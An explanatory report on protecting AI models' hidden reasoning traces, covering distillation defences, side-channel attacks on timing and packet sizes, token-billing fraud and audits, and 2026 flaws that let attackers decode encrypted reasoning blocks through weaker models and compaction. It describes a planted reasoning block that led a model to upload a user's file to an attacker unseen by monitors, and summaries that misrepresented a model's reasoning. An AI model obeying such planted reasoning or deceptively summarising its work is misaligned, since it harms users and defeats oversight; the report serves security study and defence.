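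Allouah and colleagues propose a cheaper defence, called product-of-experts. The teacher picks each token with a probability proportional to

p_T^(1−γ) × p_S^γ,

where p_S is the probability from a small proxy student and γ is the proxy's share of the say. This holds the teacher back where it is much more confident than the proxy, which is where a student would have most to learn. If the teacher gives a token 80%, the proxy gives it 20%, there is only one alternative and γ is 0.65, the token's probability falls to about 40%. The customer is then reading text shaped more by the small model than by the one they are paying for.

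Ma, Yeoh and colleagues (2026), in *Protecting Language Models Against Unauthorized Distillation through Trace Rewriting*, let the teacher write its trace normally, then have another model rewrite it. In the optimised version, a language model proposes rewriting instructions, the researchers measure how much each one harms proxy students, and the model uses those scores to propose better instructions. On GSM8K, this cut a Llama student's accuracy from 57.7% to 8.6%, while the teacher's accuracy rose from 88.8% to 91.6%. The rewriting harmed stronger students more, which Ma and colleagues take as a sign that capable models learn the corrupted patterns more thoroughly.

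A simpler explanation, and the most likely one, is that this version of the method works mainly by deleting the trace, which a provider can do without a rewriting model. Allouah and colleagues examined the GSM8K training data that Ma's team released and found that rewriting had cut the median trace from 240 words to 2, and that about 72% of the rewritten traces had five words or fewer. A student can't learn much bad reasoning from traces that short. The 8.6% is also not far from the 3.4% that a Llama student of the same size reached in Allouah's experiment with questions and answers alone, although the experiments differ.

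### Students that adapt

The original tests of antidistillation sampling used a passive student, which gives every trace equal weight. Allouah and colleagues built an adaptive student that estimates, before each training step, how much learning from each trace would improve performance on a separate set of problems. It then weights each trace in proportion to exp(ηv), where v is the estimated benefit and η is 0.5 in their experiments. If two traces had benefits of 2 and −2, the first would get 88% of the weight. Antidistillation sampling uses much the same calculation for the opposite purpose, to steer the teacher away from tokens with a high v.

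The models were the three that Savani's team used. The next table gives typical settings for each defence, with generation time relative to an undefended teacher's.

| Test and defence | Teacher | Passive student | Adaptive student | Generation time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K, none | 87% | 57% | 57% | 1.0 |
| GSM8K, antidistillation sampling | 82% | 34% | 52% | 2.9 |
| GSM8K, product-of-experts | 82% | 39% | 49% | 1.6 |
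| MATH, none | 62% | 15% | 15% | 1.0 |
| MATH, antidistillation sampling | 61% | 9% | 13% | 3.9 |
| MATH, product-of-experts | 60% | 9% | 13% | 2.3 |

On GSM8K, antidistillation sampling appeared to lower the student's accuracy by 23 points, but the adaptive student recovered about three-quarters of that loss. The defence therefore lowered the adaptive student's accuracy by only about 5 points, while the provider's own accuracy also fell by 5 points and its generation time nearly tripled. In Anthropic's test, replacing traces with summaries lowered the copier's score by 8.6 points on a harder task and did not change the teacher's answers. Summaries therefore look like the better choice for a provider, although nobody has compared the two defences on the same task.

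Simple filters recovered much less. Allouah and colleagues removed traces that contained an unexpected script or repeated a token more than eight times in a row. This raised the passive student's score by 2.6 points under antidistillation sampling and 5.5 under product-of-experts. In both cases, the adaptive student scored more than 12 points higher than the filtered passive student without using any filter. The adaptive student sent no new queries, rewrote nothing and did no reinforcement learning, so a more determined copier should recover at least as much.

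The defences also need careful tuning. Under antidistillation sampling, the teacher's accuracy fell from 82% to 21% when the 3-billion-weight proxy was replaced with one half that size. Lowering λ restored the accuracy, and the adaptive student then beat the passive one by 12 points. Product-of-experts worked better than antidistillation sampling with the smaller proxy. Its traces also scored higher when a Claude model rated whether a reader could follow and verify each step. The model's ratings mostly agreed with a person's on a sample of 30.

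These experiments use small models on mathematics problems, and the MATH scores are low and noisy. They also assume the copier has a separate set of solved problems for estimating each trace's benefit. Such problems are plentiful in school mathematics but harder to find in areas such as security work. Libon, Peetathawatchai and colleagues (2026) argue in *What Does It Mean to Break a Distillation Defense?* that anyone judging a defence should state how many queries the copier can make, how much data it has and what the service shows it, because changing any of these can change the conclusion.

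### What a few points are worth

In Anthropic's test, the student trained on summaries failed 141 of the 500 tasks and the student trained on full traces failed 98. Rerunning the weaker student on its 141 failures would add 28% to the number of runs, and if 43 of those reruns succeeded, it would match the stronger student's first attempts. The user would need tests that show which attempts failed, as SWE-bench has. For a bug without such tests, a programmer would have to spend time dealing with the extra failures.

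Summaries also save the copier money. Griot and colleagues found that compressed traces cut training time by a factor of 2.0 to 7.6 and made the finished student much cheaper to run. With the 9-billion-weight student, the copier loses three to five points but gets roughly 5 to 10 times as much accuracy per token. The queries cost the same either way, but a copier on a tight budget might still choose compressed traces even if it had the full ones.

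Progress between model versions gives a rough sense of the time involved. Pan and colleagues report that Claude Opus 4.8 leads Opus 4.7 by 3.9 points on both Terminal-Bench 2.1 and a multilingual version of SWE-bench. If points on these tests were comparable with those in Anthropic's experiment, 8.6 points would be about two such upgrades. Rivals seem to care about being one version behind. Anthropic says that when it released a new model during a copying campaign by the Chinese lab MiniMax, the lab redirected nearly half its traffic to that model within 24 hours.

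Anthropic claims that copying takes a fraction of the time and cost of independent development, but doesn't say what fraction. Estimating what the missing trace costs a copier would require knowing how much more training the student trained on summaries needs to reach 80.4%, and what that training costs. Neither 许 nor O’Shei reports either figure, the size of the students, or the number of traces they learned from.

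## What do timing, length and network traffic give away?

Encryption hides the words that pass between a user and a model, but it doesn't hide how long a reply takes or how many bytes it fills. These are examples of side channels, which leak information through timing, size or resource use instead of the intended output. Side channels have revealed a lot about users' questions and the answers they receive, including topic, language and sometimes wording, but little about hidden reasoning beyond its length.

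### What a customer can measure

Customers can learn how long a trace was without an attack, because the bill includes the token count. *Predictive Auditing of Hidden Tokens in LLM APIs via Reasoning Length Estimation* (2025) reproduces an API response that lists 2,624 reasoning tokens. Customers learn nothing new about the query from this count, since they wrote it. But a rival could rank 10,000 questions by their counts and spend its training budget on those that used the most tokens.

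A token count holds at most about 15 bits, which is too little to identify the reasoning steps, though it can help test whether a supposed copy of the trace is genuine. It is also only a rough measure of a question's difficulty, because the model may write 2,000 tokens on one attempt and 3,000 on the next. The count might also reveal that the model refused early, or that it was working through some detail in a hidden prompt, but there seems to be no published test of either on hidden reasoning. The closest measurements are of visible replies.

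Response time can also reveal facts about the model itself. *Black-Box Inference of LLM Architectural Properties with Restrictive API Access* (2026) describes an attack that estimates how many layers a model has. A model reads the whole prompt before it writes anything, and for long prompts the response time is roughly

T ≈ βLℓ²d + α,

where L is the number of layers, ℓ the prompt length and d the model's width. The attacker times models of known size to learn α and β, estimates the target's width by another method, and solves for L. But β depends on the hardware and software, so a provider with unusually fast machines could make its model look shallower than it is.

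### What an eavesdropper sees

An internet provider or the operator of a café's wifi can record every encrypted packet between a user and a chat service. Most services stream their replies, sending each token or small group of tokens as soon as the model writes it. Standard web encryption adds a fixed number of bytes to each message, so a longer token makes a longer packet.

Weiss, Ayzenshteyn and colleagues (2024), in *What Was Your Prompt?*, used those lengths to reconstruct replies. Many sentences can fit the same lengths. For example, "She has a ____ and a ____", with a four-letter and a five-letter noun missing, has at least 795,600 grammatical completions. They therefore trained a language model to infer sentences from lengths, with the previous sentence as context, and used sample replies to teach it the assistant's stock phrases. They accurately reconstructed 29% of responses and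 identified the topic of 55%. The method can't read a hidden trace that stays on the provider's servers, because the provider sends no packets for its tokens, but a streamed summary would be exposed in the same way as an answer.

Timing provides a second signal when a service uses speculative decoding, in which a small model drafts several tokens and the large model checks them all at once, keeping those consistent with its own predictions. Predictable text therefore arrives faster. *Remote Timing Attacks on Efficient Language Model Inference* (Carlini and Nasr, 2024) compared easy requests, such as counting to 100, with harder ones, such as writing a program to test for prime numbers. The June 2023 version of GPT-4 took equally long on both, but the April 2024 version was twice as fast on the easy ones.

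On the ChatGPT website, a timing attack could distinguish medical questions from programming questions about 80% of the time after one message. It identified the right language out of ten about half the time. Claude 3 Opus often put several tokens in one packet, which at first limited the attack to 60% success at telling two known queries apart. Using packet sizes to work out how many tokens each packet held raised success to 100%. These timing patterns can go out of date, however. After a month, the accuracy of the attack on GPT-3.5 suddenly fell to chance, probably because OpenAI had changed how it ran the model.

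Wei, Abdulrazzag and colleagues (2024), in *When Speculation Spills Secrets*, tried to identify which of 50 known prompts a user had sent. With the model's randomness set high, they succeeded between 24% and 99.6% of the time, depending on the type of speculative decoding, compared with 2% for guessing. *NetEcho* (2025) points out that DeepSeek's multi-token prediction could create a similar leak. When the reasoning is hidden, though, an eavesdropper sees only a single pause before the visible reply begins, not the timing of individual reasoning tokens.

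*Time Will Tell* (Zhang, Saileshwar and Lie, 2024) showed that total response time can reveal a reply's length even without streaming, because a model takes roughly the same time to generate each token. Length can in turn reveal content. In one experiment, GPT-4o sorted texts into two classes and explained each decision, and its explanations tended to be longer for one class. An observer who knew the token counts could identify the class with 86.9% precision, and one who had only response times measured over the internet could do so with 74.7% precision. The prompts in that experiment included sample answers that exaggerated the difference in length. With samples that did not exaggerate it, an observer could identify the class chosen by a smaller model, Gemma 2 9B, with 63% to 67% precision, compared with 50% for guessing.

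Response time is a noisy measure of length on a busy commercial service. The correlation between response time and token count was at least 0.987 for models on the researchers' own machine but only 0.370 for GPT-4o, whose time per token could more than double as load increased. A one-minute pause might therefore mean 6,000 hidden tokens when the service is quiet and 3,000 when it is busy. An attacker can correct for some of this by timing their own requests at the same moment.

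### Whisper Leak

McDonald and Bar Or (2025), in *Whisper Leak*, tested whether an eavesdropper could pick out one sensitive topic across 28 commercial models. They wrote 100 versions of a question about whether money laundering is legal, sent each version 100 times, and mixed in 11,716 unrelated questions from Quora. They trained a classifier to recognise the topic from packet sizes and timing, then tested it on wordings left out of its training.

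Precision is the share of flagged conversations that are about the topic, and recall is the share of conversations about the topic that the classifier flags. The main score averages precision over every level of recall. A perfect classifier scores 100%, and guessing scores about 50%. The classifier scored above 97% on seventeen of the models, between 82% and 84% on Google's Gemini models, and between 71% and 78% on Amazon's Nova models.

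One of the 28 models was OpenAI's o1-mini, which hides its reasoning. Packet sizes alone gave a score of up to 98.9%, while timing alone gave at most 64.6%. The leak therefore came mainly from the visible answer, and hiding the reasoning did almost nothing to conceal what the user had asked about.

McDonald and Bar Or estimate that if only one conversation in about 10,000 concerned the topic, an attacker could catch a fifth of these conversations on 17 models without a false alarm. This projection is the paper's most alarming figure, but the tests look too small to establish it. For four models, the projected precision drops to 10.5% when the attacker tries to catch half the conversations on the topic. One false alarm among about 2,340 background questions would produce that figure. At that rate, 10,000 conversations would yield about 4.3 false alarms and an average of 0.5 correct detections,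 and 0.5/4.8 is about 10.5%. A projected precision of 100% thus means that the test produced no false alarms in a couple of thousand conversations, and a single one would have lowered it sharply. McDonald and Bar Or themselves advise reading the projections conservatively.

Pouryousef, Lopez and colleagues (2026), in *A Large-Scale Benchmark and Risk Assessment of Traffic Analysis Attacks*, looked at broader categories. Using only the packets of the reply, they identified which of six kinds of task a user had set, such as summarising or writing code, 67.4% of the time, compared with 16.7% for guessing. They also identified the model, out of ten, about 96% of the time. These were small open models on the researchers' own server, so the figures may not apply to commercial services that pad their packets.

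The same team recorded network traffic from groups of AI agents working on ten types of task. Traffic from a single agent identified the type of task 66.5% or 78% of the time, depending on how the group was organised. This comes closer to revealing the model's working, because the pattern of calls reflects how the agents divided the job.

### How weak evidence adds up

Suppose an assistant writes an average of 1,000 hidden tokens for a travel booking and 1,300 for a contract dispute. In both cases the counts follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 400, so about two-thirds fall within 400 of the average and the two curves overlap heavily. An observer who sees one count should guess "dispute" if it is above 1,150 and "booking" if it is below, but even this best strategy is right only 65% of the time.

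If the observer averages n counts from the same user, all for queries of the same kind, the standard deviation of the average shrinks to 400/√n, while the gap of 300 between the two kinds stays the same.

| Queries observed | Correct guesses |
|---|---|
| 1 | 65% |
| 4 | 77% |
| 9 | 87% |
| 16 | 93% |
| 25 | 97% |

The table assumes that both kinds of user are equally common. In that case, sixteen counts that average 1,300 give odds of about 90 to 1 in favour of "dispute". But if only one user in a hundred handles disputes, the odds start at 99 to 1 against, and the same counts raise the chance of "dispute" to slightly under a half.

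Real data show the same growth. Zhang, Saileshwar and Lie used token counts and message sizes to guess which language someone was translating into. Their success rate rose from 48% with one request to 66% with ten, 77% with thirty and 83% with fifty. Many of the remaining errors involved French, Spanish, Portuguese and Italian, which produce similar token counts and message sizes, and more requests help only to the extent that these patterns differ between languages.

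### Neighbours on shared machines

Many providers save the numbers a model computes while processing a prompt and reuse them when a later prompt starts with the same text. This is called prompt caching, and it makes the first token arrive sooner. If unrelated customers share a cache, one of them can learn from a fast response that someone else recently sent a prompt with the same beginning.

Gu, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Auditing Prompt Caching in Language Model APIs*, tested 17 providers for such sharing in September and October 2024. One account sent a prompt of 5,000 random letters, then a second account sent a prompt with the same first 95% and measured how long the first token took to arrive. The researchers compared 250 of these times with 250 for new prompts. They found caching at eight providers and sharing between unrelated customers at seven. OpenAI was one of the seven, but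 it shared a cache between customers only for a model that turns text into lists of numbers for search. For its chat model, it shared a cache only within each customer's organisation, as it had documented.

The attack confirms a guess about a prompt, which is much easier than discovering an unknown one. Gu and colleagues couldn't extract prompts token by token, because one wrong token ruins the match and each test puts the attacker's own guess into the cache. A hidden trace would be even harder to extract, since the attacker would have to guess thousands of tokens in the right order.

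*Agent-Assisted Side-Channel Attacks on Non-Prefix KV Cache in RAG* (2026) describes a more precise attack on systems that add retrieved documents to the prompt and cache pieces from the middle of it. A correct guess at the next token brought a response in about 42 milliseconds, a clear and repeatable signal. But the researchers made sure that the right token was always among the attacker's 21 candidates, and a real vocabulary can have 100,000 tokens.

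Like caches, main memory can be shared, for example by two customers who rent separate graphics processors in one server. Song, Cao and colleagues (2026) studied this setup in *A Footprint-Sensitive Cross-GPU Timing Channel Through the Shared Host Memory Subsystem*. One customer, the attacker, repeatedly times reads of their own data, which slow down slightly while the other customer's model is writing to memory. The length of the slowdown shows how long the model spent generating text.

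When the researchers fixed the output lengths in advance, the attacker's estimates ranked them almost perfectly, with a correlation of 0.99. The correlation fell to between 0.71 and 0.80 when the model stopped on its own. The figures exclude runs in which the attacker couldn't tell where one request ended and the next began, which happened in three of nine runs on the larger models. The attacker could also use the same signal to detect one small Qwen model's refusals with 95.5% accuracy, because they were short. This didn't work on Mistral-7B, which answered most forbidden prompts at full length.

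This channel should also pick up hidden reasoning, because writing a hidden token uses the machine in the same way as writing a visible one. But Song and colleagues tested only ordinary models, and their attack did no better than chance against a production-style system that wrote to memory in short bursts.

### What usage logs record

A company's own administrators may get clearer information about staff queries than any eavesdropper. Many companies send these queries through a gateway that logs the user, the model and the token counts even when it doesn't store the text. Some gateways also include a router, which sends each query to a cheap or an expensive model depending on its content. Chen (2026) used 1.7 million real requests to examine what that choice reveals in *Sensitive-Topic Leakage Through LLM Routing Metadata*.

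One router, RouteLLM, sent requests about harassment and self-harm to the stronger model 19 percentage points less often than other requests of similar length. Given one user who often asked medical questions and one who never did, an attacker could use twenty routing decisions per user to tell which was which 71% of the time. This modest signal fell short of the 75% target Chen had set in advance, and the model that labelled the medical questions had failed Chen's accuracy check, so the result is tentative. A router that sorts queries by subject revealed more, letting an attacker tell the users apart up to 92% of the time.

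These leaks are about users' text. Chen's analysis excluded output tokens, so nobody yet knows how much more a logged count of reasoning tokens would reveal. An administrator with those counts could run the contract-dispute test above without the noise in response times.

### What the remedies leave behind

| Remedy | What remains | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| Add random padding to each packet | Whisper Leak score falls from 97.5% to 92.9% | Extra data |
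| Send five tokens at a time | Score falls from 98.2% to 94.8% | Text arrives in bursts |
| Insert fake packets | Score falls from 98.1% to 93.3% | Two to three times the traffic |
| Delay and pad every reply to match the longest | Very little | 13% to 93% more waiting in translation tests |
| Give each user a separate cache | No leak between users | Less reuse of common prompts |
| Put customers on separate memory controllers | Slowdown of 0.3 nanoseconds instead of 336 | Less freedom in placing jobs |

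The first three rows are for GPT-4o mini, which McDonald and Bar Or chose because it was unusually hard to protect. For most of the other models they tested, sending five tokens at a time removed most of the risk. But two Qwen models that already sent between four and five tokens at a time still scored 99%, so a provider would have to test its own service. OpenAI, Microsoft, Mistral and xAI all introduced defences after the researchers warned them. McDonald and Bar Or think the leakage that remains after padding probably isn't a practical threat with current methods.

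Separate caches offer the best trade-off in the table. Gu and colleagues expect them to keep much of the speed gained from caching, because different users rarely send long prompts with the same beginning. At least five providers made changes after hearing of the results, such as no longer sharing caches between organisations.

Asking a model to write replies of equal length adds almost no overhead but is an unreliable defense. When Zhang, Saileshwar and Lie told two models to give 60-word explanations, the attacker's success rate fell from 88.2% to 61.9% with GPT-4o but rose from 79.3% to 80.3% with Gemma 2.

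None of these packet defences hides the pause during which a model reasons. To obscure it, a provider could release answers only at fixed intervals. With 30-second intervals, customers would wait about 15 seconds longer on average, and an eavesdropper could still tell a short trace from a very long one.

Rounding the token counts in the billing logs may hide very little. In the contract-dispute example, suppose the provider rounds every count up to the next 1,000 tokens. An observer who sees one bill is still right 64% of the time, compared with 65% without rounding. With 16 bills, just counting how many exceed 1,000 tokens gives the right answer about 88% of the time, down from 93%. Rounding up to the next 5,000 would hide the difference almost completely, but the bill would then show the same count for a query that used 1,000 tokens as for one that used 4,900.

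### Checking the bill for unseen tokens

Customers have a reason to want more detailed token counts, because they pay for reasoning they can't see. *Invisible Tokens, Visible Bills* (2025) describes how a dishonest provider could overcharge them. The simplest fraud is to report more tokens than the model wrote. A provider could also have the model write useless filler, so that customers would be charged unfairly even though the count was accurate. The paper's argument for auditing doesn't depend on any provider having done either.

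Privacy and auditing conflict here. If a provider padded every trace to the same length to protect users, an auditor couldn't tell the padding from fraudulent filler. The provider could avoid charging for the padding, but then the bill would reveal the trace's true length.

*Predictive Auditing* proposes estimating how long the reasoning should have been and comparing the estimate with the bill. In the travel-booking example, a 10% overcharge adds 100 tokens, too few to detect on one bill because honest counts vary by 400. Over 1,600 similar queries, the average would be accurate to about 10 tokens, so someone who knew the honest average could detect the overcharge. An auditor who estimated the honest average from the provider's own past bills would include any past overcharges in the estimate.

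*CoIn* (2025) requires more evidence from the provider, which makes a numerical fingerprint of each hidden token and combines the fingerprints, step by step, into one short code that commits the provider to the whole set. A trusted auditor can then check the token count against that code and test whether the reasoning is relevant to the answer, without the customer seeing the trace. In the paper's experiments, this method detected up to 94.7% of inflated counts.

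*Token Inflation* (2026) shows how a provider could get around CoIn by reusing or inventing plausible blocks of reasoning. This could inflate the count by an average of 1,469% without CoIn detecting it, so that 1,000 real tokens would appear on the bill as nearly 15,700. The fingerprints prove that the provider has some text of that length, but not that the model wrote it while answering the question.

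Publishing the trace wouldn't fully solve the problem either. *Token Inflation* reports a net overcharge of 50.85% against another type of audit, a statistical test that tracks a provider's reports over time, even with the full reasoning text visible. The provider stayed below the test's alarm level by over-reporting on some queries and under-reporting on others.

The paper concludes that independent verification requires trusted execution, in which special hardware certifies which program ran and what it counted. The hardware could also ease the conflict with privacy by signing a monthly total for each customer. Customers could then check their bills without the company logging a count for any single query. Customers who want to know which queries are expensive would still need the itemised figures.

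## Has encryption kept exact traces secret?

For much of 2026, encryption did not keep exact traces secret. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google encrypt each reasoning trace and give the encrypted copy to the customer. No one has reported that the encryption itself was broken. But the companies' services accepted a trace from almost anyone who sent it, decrypted it for a model to read, and couldn't always stop that model from writing it out. Researchers used this flaw to recover what look like nearly exact traces from all three companies. Their method had stopped working by August 2026, but a related flaw at OpenAI lasted until October.

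### Why customers hold the traces

A language model retains nothing between requests, so each new request must include the earlier conversation. With a reasoning model, the provider also wants the earlier trace included. Suppose a coding assistant concludes that a bug is probably in the time-zone code and asks the customer's computer to run a test. The result arrives in a new request. Without the earlier trace, the model would have to work out again why the test was needed and what it had already ruled out.

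A provider could keep the trace on its own servers, but that takes storage, and some customers choose to have the provider retain no data. The cryptographer Matthew Green (2026) explains in *Let's talk about encrypted reasoning* that the service therefore has the customer store the trace as an encrypted reasoning block.

Panfilov and colleagues also point out that if every model in a family can read the same blocks, a customer can switch to a cheaper model in the middle of a conversation without losing the reasoning. This convenience caused most of the problems.

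### What authenticated encryption guarantees

None of the companies had described its encryption in detail by July 2026, but the blocks appear to use authenticated encryption, a standard method. The provider's software scrambles the trace using a secret key and a nonce, a number it should use only once. It then calculates a tag, a short code that depends on the key, the scrambled text and any readable labels attached to it (called associated data), such as the model's name. When the block comes back, the software recalculates the tag. If anyone has changed the text or the labels, the tags differ and the service rejects the block.

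Nobody without the key can read the trace, alter a block or forge a new one. Green tried changing the encrypted data and always got an error.

However, the tag doesn't show who is sending the block or whether it belongs in the current conversation. The earlier trace for 17 × 24, for example, contains a user's phone number. If the user publishes a log of the chat, a stranger can copy the encrypted block and send it from another account. The block is genuine, so the tag matches and the service decrypts it. To prevent this, the provider could include the user's account number in the labels and compare it with the account making the request.

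Green concluded that OpenAI and Anthropic each probably used a single key for all customers, so anyone who stole a company's key could read every block encrypted with it. He also thought Anthropic's 12-byte nonces were "probably a bit too short", though this is a minor risk compared with a service that decrypts blocks for strangers. If Anthropic chose the nonces at random, a trillion blocks under one key would have about a 1 in 160,000 chance of containing a repeated nonce, which could expose the two blocks that shared it.

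### Green's replays

In the post, published on 29 May 2026, Green reported that both services accepted old blocks in the wrong order, in new sessions and from different accounts. Acceptance didn't prove that a model used the replayed text, so he looked for traces of it in the answers. In one test, GPT-5.5 reasoned about a social security number. Green moved the block to a session on a different account, and the number appeared in the reply although he hadn't asked for it.

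That was content leakage between accounts, but Green couldn't reproduce it on demand. If he had told the original model not to reveal a value, the later session usually didn't reveal it either. He also looked for the companies' own system prompts and found that the API models had none, but would make up plausible ones when pushed. A decoded trace could contain similar fabrications.

Green's other experiment showed that the length of a trace can reveal a secret in a developer's prompt. The side-channel papers described above had not tested this. If one value of the secret makes the model do much more hidden work than another, the block is longer, the token count is higher and the reply takes more time, even when the visible answer is identical. Green read one eight-bit value in 80 trials, ten for each bit. Better encryption can't fix this, because the leak comes from the amount of work the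 model does.

OpenAI told Green that it couldn't reproduce his results. Anthropic replied that it saw no security implications in replays or side channels, though it might add a warning for developers. Green thought this was reasonable but still urged both companies to stop blocks from working across sessions and accounts before anyone found a harmful use for them.

### Weaker models that read stronger models' traces

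Panfilov and colleagues found a harmful use within three months. Providers train their best models to refuse requests for hidden reasoning, but their cheaper models often lack the same defences. A cheaper model could read blocks from an expensive one, so the researchers got the cheaper model to transcribe them. This avoided the expensive model's refusals because the request never went to that model.

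Whether a block from one model worked in another depended on the company. In July 2026, any Gemini model the researchers tested could read any other's traces. The same was true of Claude models, except that only Fable 5 could read Fable 5's traces. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 models could read each other's traces and those of earlier generations, but the earlier models couldn't read GPT-5.6 traces.

These differences affected how hard the extraction was. For Anthropic's models, the researchers could use Claude Haiku 4.5, the weakest one available, and the same request worked throughout their main test. For GPT-5.6 traces, they had to use another GPT-5.6 model, try repeatedly, and get around additional safeguards. The Fable 5 exception shows how much a simple restriction can help, because it kept weaker models from being used in the attack. It doesn't show whether a more persistent attack could have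 extracted the traces using Fable 5 itself.

Panfilov and colleagues estimate that decoding 10,000 long traces with Haiku 4.5 would cost about $720, not including the original queries. A copier who took the blocks from public logs wouldn't have to pay for those queries. The provider would also be less likely to notice, because monitoring its best model for suspicious requests would turn up none.

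### How exact were the copies?

The researchers had no original traces to compare against, so they compared token counts. They extracted traces for 120 problems from Codeforces, a programming contest site, and sent each one back to the model that had written the original, so that the same software would count its tokens. For most problems, the count was close to the number of reasoning tokens the API had reported.

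The close match in length is good evidence against several other explanations. A summary would have been much shorter. A model solving the problem afresh might write more on harder problems, but nothing would make its output match the original's length so closely. In the paper's main illustration, the decoding model received the block without the problem, so what it wrote about the problem must have come from the block.

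A decoded trace can have the right length and still contain wrong words. If the phone number in the multiplication trace came out as 555-0143 instead of 555-0142, the token count would probably be the same. A decoder could also drop a sentence in one place and add one of the same length elsewhere. A token count carries only about 15 bits of information, so it can rule out many wrong copies but can't identify the correct one. The check also requires the API's count to be accurate, which Panfilov and colleagues assume because the count determines what customers pay.

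The evidence is stronger for near-exact recovery of most traces than for the accuracy of any particular detail in them. A few wrong words would hardly matter to someone copying a model by training a student model on its traces, but one wrong character makes a password useless. A provider could settle whether the decoded text is accurate by comparing it with its own copies. Outsiders could decode the same block several times, since invented passages would tend to change between attempts while copied passages stayed the same.

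The decoded traces also cast doubt on the official summaries. Panfilov and colleagues found many unfaithful summaries. On a geometry problem from the 2025 AIME, an American mathematics competition, Claude Opus 4.8's summary described an orderly derivation from the law of cosines. In the decoded trace, the model recognised the problem and stated the correct answer, 60, before any working. If the decoding is accurate, a customer who read only the summary would have been misled about how the model got its answer.

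### Secrets in published logs

The method also worked on other people's traces. Panfilov and colleagues found 367 pieces of personal information and 182 credentials in 315,320 published blocks, which came from 6,708 logs of AI agents' work on GitHub and Hugging Face, two sites for sharing code and data. Only 0.3% of the blocks contained a leak, but a log held 47 blocks on average, and 4.9% of the logs contained at least one leak.

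Much of the personal information belonged to fictional people researchers had invented to test agents, but real users' sessions still yielded 62 API keys and 33 passwords. A language model labelled the data, so the counts may include some mistakes.

Private details repeatedly ended up in encrypted traces because users had asked the agent to remove them from a log. The model listed the details in its trace to find them, so the encrypted block still contained them after the agent cleaned the visible log. Of 704 items that the researchers recovered from real users' traces, 64 appeared nowhere in the visible chat, although the decoding model might have invented some of those 64.

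Portable blocks could also carry instructions into another user's model. An attacker could publish a session containing a block in which a model had reasoned its way to a harmful instruction. If someone resumed the session, their own model would receive the block and treat it as its own earlier thinking. In one test, a GPT-5.6 model wrote a script that edited a presentation as the user had asked but also uploaded it to the attacker's server. The block's tag was valid because one of OpenAI's models had written the block. Neither the user nor a monitor reading the visible conversation could have seen the instruction.

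### The campaign in July

While the researchers were running their tests, others were already extracting traces on a larger scale. OpenAI's *Disrupting a coordinated model-distillation campaign*, published on 30 September 2026, dates the first activity to the first week of July. Johnson (2026), in *OpenAI reveals ‘novel’ encryption bypass used in distillation attack*, explains that the operators moved encrypted reasoning into a separate conversation and had the model write it out in plain text, exploiting the same basic flaw. According to OpenAI, they did not break the encryption or get into a database.

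According to Johnson, OpenAI saw 16,000 suspicious requests from 4,000 users on 24 and 25 July. The number of suspicious users had reached 15,000 by 28 July, when OpenAI says it fully stopped the operation. The Japanese news site 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、AIの「推論」抜き取り対策を公表* (2026) notes that the 16,000 requests were attempts, not successes, so the number of traces the operators obtained remains unknown. The operators had good reason to want exact traces, because in OpenAI's comparison of training materials, students trained on them scored 36.0% on a test of exploiting known software flaws, while students trained on summaries scored 26.2%. The order reversed when the students had little room to reason.

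OpenAI attributes a "core cluster" of the activity to people working on behalf of Moonshot AI, the maker of the Kimi models, but isn't sure that all the activity was connected. Johnson found no technical evidence for the attribution in OpenAI's post, and OpenAI declined to provide more for security reasons. It is also unclear whether the operators got the idea from Green's post, which appeared a month before the campaign began.

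Panfilov and colleagues looked for signs that open models had already learned from closed models' reasoning. They started Kimi K3's reasoning with the first 1% of a decoded Opus 4.8 trace, then let it finish reasoning and answer. On a scale from 0 to 1, the overlap between Kimi's answers and Opus's rose from 0.16 to 0.31 on 15 science and mathematics problems, and from 0.20 to 0.29 on 15 others. The same treatment barely changed the answers of Inkling, another open model.

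This would be expected if Kimi K3 had trained on Claude's outputs, but that training could have used ordinary visible answers instead of stolen traces. Panfilov and colleagues say the analysis can't establish that any distillation took place. It also provides little evidence about the July campaign, which targeted OpenAI's models.

### The compaction flaw

By August, the companies' repairs had stopped Panfilov's method. Researchers at the security company Xint confirmed this in OpenAI's case, but that same month they found another way to extract OpenAI's reasoning traces. *Stealing OpenAI Reasoning Traces via Compaction Smuggling* (Becker, 2026) describes the flaw that made this possible.

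Long conversations become expensive and eventually too long for a model to process, so OpenAI offers compaction, in which a model condenses the conversation into a different kind of encrypted block. The August repair prevented one model from reading another's reasoning, but reasoning could still pass between models through compaction. The model that had written the reasoning could read it while compacting the conversation, and other models could open the resulting block.

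OpenAI fixed the flaw on 23 October and paid Xint a $6,000 reward. The company had announced in September that it had fixed the bug that let users decrypt one conversation's reasoning in another, but this related route was still open. Although the August repair had restricted reasoning blocks, a different feature could read the same reasoning and pass it on. Any other feature that can access old traces needs the same scrutiny.

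### Tying a block to its place

Panfilov and colleagues propose adding more information to the labels that the tag protects. An account number is the simplest addition. It would stop strangers from decoding blocks they found in public logs, but it wouldn't hinder a rival who had paid for the queries from its own account. The block also needs a label that ties it to one conversation. They suggest a code of the form

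c = H(user ‖ session ‖ H(τ ‖ s₂) ‖ s₁),

where τ is the previous trace, ‖ means joining pieces of data end to end, and s₁ and s₂ are extra values known as salts. H is a hash function, which turns any text into a short fingerprint that changes completely if the text changes. The service stores c in the labels of the next block. If someone moves that block to another session, or puts a different trace before it, the service calculates a different code and rejects it.

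Panfilov and colleagues acknowledge that an attacker could still replay a whole conversation in its original order, but point out that this requires the complete session instead of a single block.

OpenAI introduced a form of this binding with GPT-6.2, released in November. According to 日本時事新聞, the service ties each piece of reasoning to the conversation history that produced it and discards later reasoning if an earlier message changes. Older model families with weaker protection can no longer read newer models' traces.

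These defences also affect honest developers, whose programs often replace old messages with summaries, shorten tool results or change settings partway through. Each of these changes now makes the service discard reasoning, so the model has to reason again, which takes more time and tokens and can make the answer worse. OpenAI advises developers to add new messages at the end and leave earlier ones unchanged. Developers who need to shorten the history can use OpenAI's compaction feature, which keeps the later reasoning. Anthropic's new defences also required some developers to change their programs.

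| Repair | What it blocks | What it leaves open | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bind blocks to an account | Strangers decoding published blocks | Customers decoding their own blocks | Sharing sessions between accounts |
| Bind blocks to a conversation | Moving a block elsewhere | Replaying the whole conversation | Editing history loses reasoning |
| Bar other models | Decoding by a weaker model | Features that run on the same model | Switching models loses reasoning |
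| Retire old keys | Decoding blocks from before the repair | New blocks | Old sessions can't resume fully |
| Keep traces on the server | Collecting or publishing blocks | Asking the model for its reasoning | Storage and data retention |
| Delete traces after each turn | Extraction from earlier requests | Extraction during the current request | The model repeats work |

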